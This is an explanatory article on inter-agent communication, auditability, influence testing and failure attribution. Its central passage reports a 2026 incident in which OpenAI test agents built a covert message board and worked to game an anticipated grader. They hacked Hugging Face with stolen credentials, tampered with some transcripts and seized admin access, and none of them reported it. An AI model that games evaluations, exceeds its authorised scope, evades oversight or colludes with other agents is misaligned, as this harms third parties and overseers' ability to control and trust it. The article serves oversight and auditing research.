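# Shared reasoning and explicit messages between AI agents: what each lets an inspector see

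## How agents pass information, and what an inspector needs to know

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents working on a common job. Each agent is a running instance of a language model, a program that continues text, and has its own task or role. Several agents may be copies of the same model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there.

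Agents working on the same job usually share information by writing each other messages in plain language, which people can read afterwards. Other designs let agents work from common files, read each other's reasoning as it appears, or exchange numbers that are never converted into text. The choice affects speed and accuracy, as well as how much an inspector (such as an auditor or an engineer investigating a failure) can find out about which agent influenced which.

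### What a model reads and what it computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the tokens it has to work from when it produces the next one, including instructions, documents, tool results, messages from other agents and its own writing so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a model that has received "Thanks for all the". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary, including "fish", a probability of coming next. Software picks one and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. Changing the earlier text changes the probabilities. If the phrase followed the text of a letter to a hospital ward, "help" would become more likely and "fish" less likely. Agent A influences agent B when something A produced becomes one of the things that B's next token depends on.

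Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, the chain of thought, goes into the model's own context and serves as working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought. How faithfully the text reflects the model's computation is a separate question. Other agents see this reasoning only if the software running the system puts it into their context.

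Beneath the text there are only numbers. A transformer is a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or more, and at each layer the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the token's hidden state. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the hidden state for "it" has to draw on both "chicken" and "road", since the sentence could go on "was too tired" or "was too wide". The mechanism that does the drawing is attention. For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values by those weights:

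aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns scores into weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again.

Each token's cache entry depends on all the tokens before it, so the same word has different entries in different places (*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, 2023). For example, the entry for "300" after a paragraph about feet differs from the one after a paragraph about metres. An entry is therefore more than a coded form of a word, and copying part of a cache also copies traces of the earlier text.

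### One unit error, five arrangements

Suppose agents A and B have to work out how much cable a building needs. Both have the supplier's sheet, which lists the distance as 300 under the small column heading "feet". The draft calculation treats it as 300 metres, and A notices the mistake. B then writes the final answer as 91 metres, and an inspector wants to know where the correction came from.

In the most familiar arrangement, A sends B an explicit message saying that the sheet is in feet, so B should use 91 metres. An explicit message has a beginning, an end and usually a named sender. Some systems paste one agent's output into the next agent's prompt. Others use a fixed form with fields for the task, the input, the result and the reasoning, as Hua, Ye and colleagues describe in *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025). The record contains the text, the sender, the recipient and the time. The inspector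 can conclude from it that A had the correction and that it reached B before B answered. The inspector can't tell how A spotted the heading unless the system also kept A's chain of thought.

With a shared text store, A doesn't have to address anyone. It adds "supplier lengths are in feet" to the project's notes, and B opens the file an hour later. In some of the systems that Hua and colleagues describe, each block of shared memory has a label showing who added it and when. In others, agents write on a "blackboard" divided by topic, and each agent follows only the part that concerns it. With labels and a log of file reads, the inspector knows nearly as much as with a message, except that B may have read forty other notes in the same minute. Without labels, the inspector knows much less. A might also skip the note and change 300 to 91 in the calculation. B then gets the right answer without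 ever seeing the error, and if the store keeps only the latest version, no trace of the old figure remains.

Writing all this text takes time and computation, which the next two arrangements are meant to avoid. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the alternatives, notes that the sender has to produce a message token by token and the receiver then has to process the same tokens. Agents that take turns also wait for each other. *Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) observes that if one of them works ahead in the meantime, it may find at the end of the turn that it has duplicated or contradicted another agent's work.

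Text also loses information. By Liu's figures, picking one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind that pick has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. Part of that capacity holds the alternatives and their probabilities. The comparison overstates the difference, since a message has many tokens and much of the hidden state may be of no use to other agents. But some information is still lost, since A's message contains the conclusion about feet and may well omit that A was only fairly sure of it.

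In a shared live context, each agent sees the others' reasoning token by token. Hsu and colleagues contrast this with turn-taking, where B's reasoning depends on the finished reasoning of the agents that went before. In a live context, B's next token depends on the prompt and everything that every agent has written so far. For example, when A has written only "300, but the column is in fe", B can switch to 91 halfway through a sentence about ordering 300 metres.

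Even if every word is saved, the inspector also needs to know the order in which the agents wrote them, down to the token. Separate transcripts for each agent don't record this. In one version of the Group Think design, each agent has its own block of positions in the sequence, but the agents alternate as they write, so a printout by position would put the words in the wrong order. With exact timing, the inspector can establish that agent A's half-sentence was visible to agent B when B changed course, but everything else A had written was visible too, so timing alone can't show which part B responded to.

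In latent communication, A sends B no written message. After A has processed the supplier's sheet, software takes part of A's internal state (such as a hidden state or a piece of the KV cache) and inserts it into B's computation. B writes "91 metres". The word "feet" appears only on the supplier's sheet. An ordinary transcript would contain B's prompt and answer, and a more careful log would also record the time and size of the transfer. Even if someone saved the vectors, a person could not read them without special tools. The inspector can tell from the log that B received something from A before answering, but not whether it included the unit error.

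In the final case, A and B are copies of one model, running separately, each with the supplier's sheet and no way to reach the other. Both answer 91 metres, so the inspector has two unconnected transcripts that match. Copies of a model given the same input tend to catch and miss the same things, so the match does not establish that there is a hidden channel, and it should not count as two independent checks. If the model is prone to skipping column headings, both copies may well answer 300.

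### Legibility, auditability and monitoring

Asking whether a system of agents is "transparent" combines several questions. One is legibility, or whether a person can read the record at all. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility by whether a typical person can follow the reasoning without help. Muddled or mistaken reasoning passes if a reader can follow it. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed. Reasoning in a different language from the prompt can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on legibility but define it differently, and proposes a common scale from 0 to 4.

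Auditability depends on whether the record is complete and tied to its authors. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) gives a good test, which is whether someone who was not there can reconstruct what happened from evidence they can check themselves. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) break auditability into five things an auditor must be able to establish: what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

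Nian and colleagues stress that one missing field can leave an inspector unable to answer a question, however many events the log contains. For example, if the log shows that A messaged B at 14:02 but omits the text, nobody can reconstruct the event. If the firm requires two agents to check every unit conversion independently, an inspector can't tell whether they followed the rule from a log that omits what B had read. Nian and colleagues also grade protection against tampering, from records that anyone can alter unnoticed up to entries with digital signatures.

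Monitoring means noticing trouble while it is happening. Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor as an automated system that reads an agent's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything that looks suspicious, so that the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it further. A flawless archive that nobody opens until the cable arrives can be audited, but it is no use for monitoring. A monitor might also stop an absurd order based on the order alone, without identifying which agent started it.

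A record can have some of these properties without the others. Signed copies of A's vectors would be hard to tamper with, but an inspector couldn't read them. If the record were an unsigned note saying "use 91", the inspector could read it but couldn't tell from the note who wrote it.

### Exposure is not influence

In the easiest case, the explicit message, the log shows that A's correction reached B and that B then answered 91. This is exposure, meaning that A's output was available to B. Influence is a stronger claim, that B would have behaved differently without that output. B also had the supplier's sheet, so it may have read the heading for itself and already been working toward 91 when the message arrived. The log of who read what would be identical whether or not the message influenced B, and adding more detail of the same kind would not change that.

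*Agent libOS* (2026) presents a system for running agents that keeps linked records of model calls, tool calls and their results. It describes the links as structural relations between records and does not claim that they show what caused a decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls, but that the tracking of influence, and of origins across several agents, remains fragmented.

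An inspector cannot rely on asking B what information it used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked them to name any information they had relied on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. The other two named it more often, but they also named suggestions that had made no difference. A user's suggestion is not quite the same as a message from another agent, but there is no clear reason to expect agents to report the influence of messages much more accurately.

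An inspector can test, within limits, whether A's message influenced B by removing the message, holding everything else fixed, and running B again. Zhou and colleagues use this test to define influence. B answers once with A's message and then four times without it, because models choose tokens partly at random and a single rerun could mislead. If B originally answered 91 and the reruns produce 91 once or never, the message counts as influential. If they produce it three or four times, B would probably have given that answer anyway. If they produce it twice, the result is inconclusive.

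Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied debates among three copies of one model. They also ran a control in which each copy got the same questions and the same number of rounds but never saw the others' replies. Without that control, an agent that changed its mind on its own would look like one that another agent had persuaded. They also found that the same text influenced an agent differently depending on whether the agent took it for its own earlier text or another agent's, so an inspector needs to know how the message was labelled for the receiving agent, as well as what it contained.

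Deleting one message at a time can also miss influence. Suppose a third agent, C, had also told B about the feet. B would still answer 91 if either A's or C's message were deleted alone, but would answer 300 if both were deleted. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) therefore deletes messages in groups as well as one at a time. It counts a predicted reduction as confirmed only if the response under study becomes at most half as frequent and the 95 percent intervals for the two rates do not overlap. Even then, the paper claims only an effect at the decision it measured. The replay does not identify the model's internal reasoning or prove that every deleted message was necessary.

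How easy such a test is to run depends on the channel. An engineer can delete a message or restore yesterday's version of a notes file. In a live context, A and B have been reacting to each other since the first few tokens, so removing A's words halfway through leaves in place B's earlier text, which those words already influenced. Latent communication is easier to test than to read, because an engineer can blank out the vectors or swap in others without understanding them, then see whether B still writes 91. If the agents never had a channel, B will still answer 91 after the inspector removes A.

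## Explicit messages at scale: the OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In the cable example, an inspector had to account for one message between two agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in tests at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had given them. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents communicated almost entirely in text, most of which survived, so the case shows how much an outsider can reconstruct from explicit messages when there are too many to read.

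*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

### How separate tests came to share a board

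OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

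Many of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 percent were among those 198.

The sandboxes shared only a store called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. An agent with an impossible task had found that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folders' names. On the evening of 8 July, it used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

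Most of the messages were about cheating on the test. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they assumed a grader would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. The agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and turned to Hugging Face largely for clues about how the grading worked. Between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its servers and copy private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

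### What a message contained

The agents started their folder names with "zz" because the tool they used to list folders sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, which put these names at the top. Next came the type of message, such as a question, an answer or an alert, and often the names that the agents had chosen for themselves. This request dates from the morning of 9 July (shortened here):

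`zzASK_PHASEONE[big]_TO_PHASEONE10841_OS0829_ … CAN_YOU_SHARE_PRIOR_FULL_NOTES … REPLY_zzANSWER_PHASEONE[big]`

The bracketed word replaces the part of the name that OpenAI withheld. The agent PHASEONE10841 had started the board. The sender was a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget.

| Part of the message | What an inspector gets from it |
|---|---|
| `zzASK` | The message is a question, so there may be a reply on the board. |
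| `PHASEONE[big]` | The name the sender gave itself, which the inspector can look for in the transcripts. |
| `TO_PHASEONE10841` | The intended reader, whose transcript should show whether it read the request and what it did next. |
| `OS0829` | Apparently the time, 08:29 (a message marked OS2113 dates from 21:13). |
| `CAN_YOU_SHARE_PRIOR_FULL_NOTES` | The sender did not have these notes yet, so if it uses them later, it probably got them from the reply. |
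| `REPLY_zzANSWER_PHASEONE[big]` | The label to search for to find the answer. |

A strict search by Wijk and colleagues found 24,778 messages with a "to" or "from" in this style, and they suspect the true number is much higher. They also sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July by type. About 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked for something, 6,700 reported results and 3,800 coordinated work. The coordination messages included commands such as HOLD and VETO, which agents used to keep others from interfering with shared equipment.

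Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message does not prove who sent it. On 13 July one agent told the board that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Agents then began to use digital signatures, and by the end of that day 19 of them had signed 429 messages, less than one percent of the traffic. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. For nearly all the messages, an inspector can confirm the sender only by finding the transcript of the agent that posted the message.

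### Matching messages to their writers

Wijk and colleagues had two main sources. One was a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, because a folder name has room for only a little text. Together, the entries amounted to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. In a transcript, the investigators could find the command that posted a message, or see when an agent received one and what it wrote next in its reasoning.

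The board also let them check whether they had all the transcripts, since an agent or its software must have posted every message. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found the writer of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the test with around 300 messages and traced 25 percent of them. It later supplied a much larger set, selected by whether the transcript contained the board's address.

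With the larger set, an AI model searched for the origin of 100 randomly chosen messages, excluding file fragments. It traced 93 to the exact actions that posted them. The investigators believe it also found the right agent for six more, though not the action, and it found no writer for the remaining one. Most of the actions it could not find came after the point where a transcript was cut short or during activity lost when an agent's virtual computer was reset.

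Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of it. But the sample is small. By a standard 95 percent interval, 99 out of 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 94.5 percent, and 93 out of 100 with a share from 86 to 97 percent. OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not have revealed an agent missing from both.

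The check covered writers, and establishing who read what is harder. An agent that listed the board received thousands of folder names at once. By the evening of 9 July, according to one agent's post, the top-level list alone was 14 megabytes. Counting every listed name as read would mean that nearly everything had been available to nearly everyone. The investigators therefore counted a message as read only if the agent had responded to it meaningfully. This makes the data more useful but leaves out messages that may have influenced an agent without any visible reaction.

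### What the tracing established

When the newcomer asked for notes, PHASEONE10841 read the request, reasoned that it should share its notes and posted them as a file. The newcomer read the file and reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that it did not need to inspect a certain piece of source code because its predecessor had already done so. An inspector can follow the information from one agent to the other and see the second agent skip work because of it.

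The newcomer became one of the board's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July. These figures are rough because the calculation combines two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. Agents that accepted the newcomer's assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received an assignment that came from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent.

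The investigators could also follow some projects through several agents. In one, an agent proposed a way to learn how the grading worked, and a few others tried it on 9 July with partial success. The idea then faded until the coordinator read the early reports and put three agents in charge of reviving it. They recruited agents that were close to the end of their budgets, and one recruit got a useful result with help from at least half a dozen others. Post counts would not have identified the agents that mattered here, since the recruit's contribution depended on an idea from two days earlier and on a coordinator that ran none of the experiments.

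Receiving an assignment does not show that an agent acted because of it, though, and many agents were already working on the coordinator's projects before it began handing out tasks. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the grading software or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check these labels closely, but assignments were probably not the main reason most agents joined. News of a breakthrough seems to have mattered more. Participation rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to over 90 percent after one of them confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers.

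Some apparent copying on the board was probably coincidence. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, frustrated by the crowded top-level list, did the same. The investigators think this agent came up with the idea separately, and in its reasoning it treated the mailbox as a new convention. In the earliest clear case of copying the investigators found, which came later, an agent opened another's mailbox about seven minutes after it appeared, wrote in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and created its own. From the folders alone, all of these mailboxes would have looked like one idea spreading.

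Some transcripts contain both an agent's intention and its change of mind. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but stopped, reasoning that the task did not cover outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

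These are about the strongest evidence of influence that a record can provide without rerunning the agent. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun most of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. The agent that stopped might have persuaded itself to resume the attack even without the GO.

Instead, they had an AI model score each reading of a message from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it was doing. They squared the scores before adding them, so one reading that completely redirected an agent counted as much as 25 that barely affected one. A small share of the messages accounted for much of the total. The highest-ranked post was a bundle of code for one of the shared cheating projects. The scores help identify messages worth reading, but they are weaker evidence than a rerun because they rely on an AI model's judgement of what changed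 an agent's behaviour.

### What the record left out

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst error was about nine hours. Known times also tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to estimate.

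A timing error of a few minutes can matter a great deal in working out who had an idea first, though it makes little difference to the overall history of a two-day project. In one line of work, at least three agents appear to have succeeded before the one whose post made the method popular. The investigators do not know why the earlier methods failed to spread, and they mention timing errors as one possible explanation.

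The agents also communicated elsewhere. Another board was active in a different part of Artifactory five hours before the main one started, and some agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. They saw several attempts to edit or delete posts and none that succeeded. They could not rule out that some had, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it.

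Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered small parts of at least 96 transcripts, whereas OpenAI states in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

Even a complete message could be hard for people to understand. The agents wrote in clipped strings of abbreviations, which other agents often understood immediately, perhaps because they were all copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The investigators, however, at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of some large project and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They usually needed the writer's and reader's transcripts to work out what a message was about. Agents' language can drift further from ordinary English in other settings, but even these messages, which were made of English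 words, were obscure to outsiders.

### An investigation that depended on AI

Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, label behaviour and write up the findings. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of the model), or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

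This analysis was often unreliable. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators say that a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had given the agent their approval. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they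 would have noticed.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. If the model identifies the command that posted a message, a person can open the transcript and check. A claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much harder to verify, because it depends on the model having detected deception across more than a thousand transcripts. Using another company's model for part of the work would have helped show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements were too lenient.

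Critics also objected to the terms of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside team to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but the team saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Some readers complained that the team was too small, that OpenAI had limited it to seven questions, and that an investigation is not fully independent if the company under investigation can redact the results. OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting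 and redaction decisions.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was far more impressed by the outside report than by OpenAI's own, which he thought contained too little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. The outside team's agreed terms excluded those subjects. The team's seven questions also did not cover how OpenAI had monitored the agents or responded to early signs, so the evidence on those points comes from OpenAI itself.

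### A record that nobody was reading

By OpenAI's account, the messages began two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and started leaving their own. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI's technical report says the staff recognised an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

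Heavy use by the agents then knocked out Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI closed the security hole it had found and rebuilt the system, which also cleared the board. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the board or did not understand its importance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

OpenAI discovered what was happening on 19 and 20 July, about a week after the attack had ended. Unusual account activity triggered the alert that started the investigation, and nobody had been following the messages. None of the agents reported the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person.

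Meanwhile, old messages and files remained available to new agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents could influence the later ones without still running or having left the material for them.

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if the people who receive it act on it, and OpenAI staff had found the board on 27 June and let the run continue.

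OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

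## Who caused the failure, when every message is logged

Wijk and colleagues could trace most messages on the OpenAI agents' board to the agents that posted them. It is harder to work out which agent caused a bad result, even in a small team whose messages are all logged. Researchers call this failure attribution, or identifying the agent that caused a failure and the step (one agent's turn) at which it did so. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses.

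### Naming the agent and the step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that need web searches, files or calculation. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that 126 came from teams of agents that software assembled for the particular question, and 58 from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed. The logs from the software-assembled teams have at most 10 steps, while some Magentic-One logs have more than 100. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

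The experts had to find the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. Let τ be the actual run, and τ(i,t) the run as it would have gone if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, Who&When labels the earliest as the cause of the failure. In the imagined run, everything before step *t* stays the same and the later agents adjust and act correctly. Under this generous assumption, correcting the first serious mistake will nearly always make the run succeed. The experts worked from the logs, so each label is their informed opinion about what a rerun would show.

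Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same answers in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. These are the percentages it got right without knowing the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
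|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents before deciding. In the short logs, all three methods named the right step less often than guessing would. Knowing the correct answer to the task helped, raising the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.5 percent on those logs. On Magentic-One logs of 93 steps or more, the methods found the right step very rarely or never.

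The paper's headline figures, 53.5 percent for agents and 14.2 percent for steps, come from different methods. Each is an average over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer.

### Better readers and fuller logs

The scores have since risen, mostly because the models have improved. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the raw logs and asked for an answer in one go. It found the right step in 46.4 percent of the runs by assembled teams, compared with 13.5 percent for GPT-4o earlier.

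The researchers then had one AI agent turn each log into a graph. Each node summarised what an agent had received and produced, and each link showed where later work had reused something connected with the error. A second AI agent worked backwards from a suspicious node, moving the blame to an earlier node only if the raw log confirmed that the later one had inherited the mistake. This raised the score to 55.2 percent for steps and 71.2 percent for agents.

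With the graph, Opus 5 found the correct step in 69 of 125 logs, up from 58. On the longer Magentic-One logs, it found the step in 17 of 58, up from 13, but two older methods had already reached 17. As of August 2026, the best published result on these longer logs still missed the step in about seven out of ten runs.

Even with a complete log, it can be hard to tell which agent caused a failure, partly because a wrong statement often passes through several agents and appears in all their messages. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. Tracing the answer back to its source leads to the program's output, but the agent introduced the error.

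BLADE therefore uses an AI model to judge whether the receiving agent in selected handoffs used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. On 1,228 failed runs, this method found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than having the same model read the whole log at once. Guo and colleagues also tried giving the model only the links between steps, which don't show what an agent did with the information it received, and the results were mixed. Adding the judgements about how agents had used the information improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs they checked.

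Many of those runs come from Who&When Pro, a successor with a firmer basis for its labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, although an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the benchmark's multi-agent runs because existing methods already get nearly all the single-agent runs right.

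The Who&When logs also leave out some of the instructions and context each agent had when it wrote its messages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of the cases. They collected 220 new failures with the agents' inputs and a description of each system. An AI agent that could search these full records found the right step in 30 percent of runs and the right agent in 66 percent. Without the inputs and system description, the figures were 17 and 54 percent.

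Ordinary monitoring software often keeps much less than that. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five leading models on different versions of the record from artificial runs with planted faults. When the record contained only the fields that fit common monitoring standards, such as event names, status and links between events, the models still recognised almost every failure but located its origin at most 0.5 percent of the time. With the full record, they located it in 34 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. These were simple runs with one type of planted fault, and the same models found the decisive step in only 10 to 24 percent of Chen and colleagues' natural failures.

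Zhu and Pu also made pairs of runs in which the fault had different origins but the visible logs were identical, so the only correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. In the richer of these logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a culprit in 12.5 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. An inspector who relies on an AI to read logs needs some way to catch this, because the model may answer confidently even when the log doesn't support an answer.

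### When two agents could each have prevented the error

Human experts disagree about blame too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement came from different ideas of how the work should have gone. For example, one engineer might expect a team of agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

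In and colleagues conclude that models had scored badly on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only one answer, and that they do well when several answers count. This is probably part of the explanation. But an engineer reading a 33-step log may also overlook a mistake that they would recognize if somebody pointed it out. The study did not include a discussion that could have separated such oversights from real differences of opinion.

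Some disagreements would survive any amount of discussion. Suppose that in the cable job A reads the supplier's sheet and B has to check A's units. A misses the heading "feet" and sends B a message saying "300 metres". B approves it without opening the sheet, and the firm orders 300 metres of cable instead of 91. The engineers can save the run at each step, correct one agent's action, and run the rest again:

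| What the engineers correct | Cable ordered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 metres |
| A's reading of the sheet | 91 metres |
| B's check | 91 metres |
| Both | 91 metres |

Both errors are decisive by Zhang and colleagues' test, and under their rule A is responsible because A acted first. Chen and colleagues instead blame the step at which failure became inevitable. Failure was not inevitable while a checker could still have caught the mistake, so under their rule B is responsible, and the same log and reruns are consistent with both verdicts.

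Looking at many orders may not settle which agent is at fault either. If A misreads one sheet in ten and B misses half of A's errors, 5 percent of orders will be wrong. Halving either A's error rate or B's miss rate would reduce that to 2.5 percent. An engineer might reasonably fix whichever agent is cheaper to fix, but that is a decision about repairs, and the engineer can't make it from the log.

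### What kinds of failure are common

Counting verdicts over many runs can still be useful when each verdict is doubtful. With all three methods, GPT-4o correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, although it was often wrong about individual runs.

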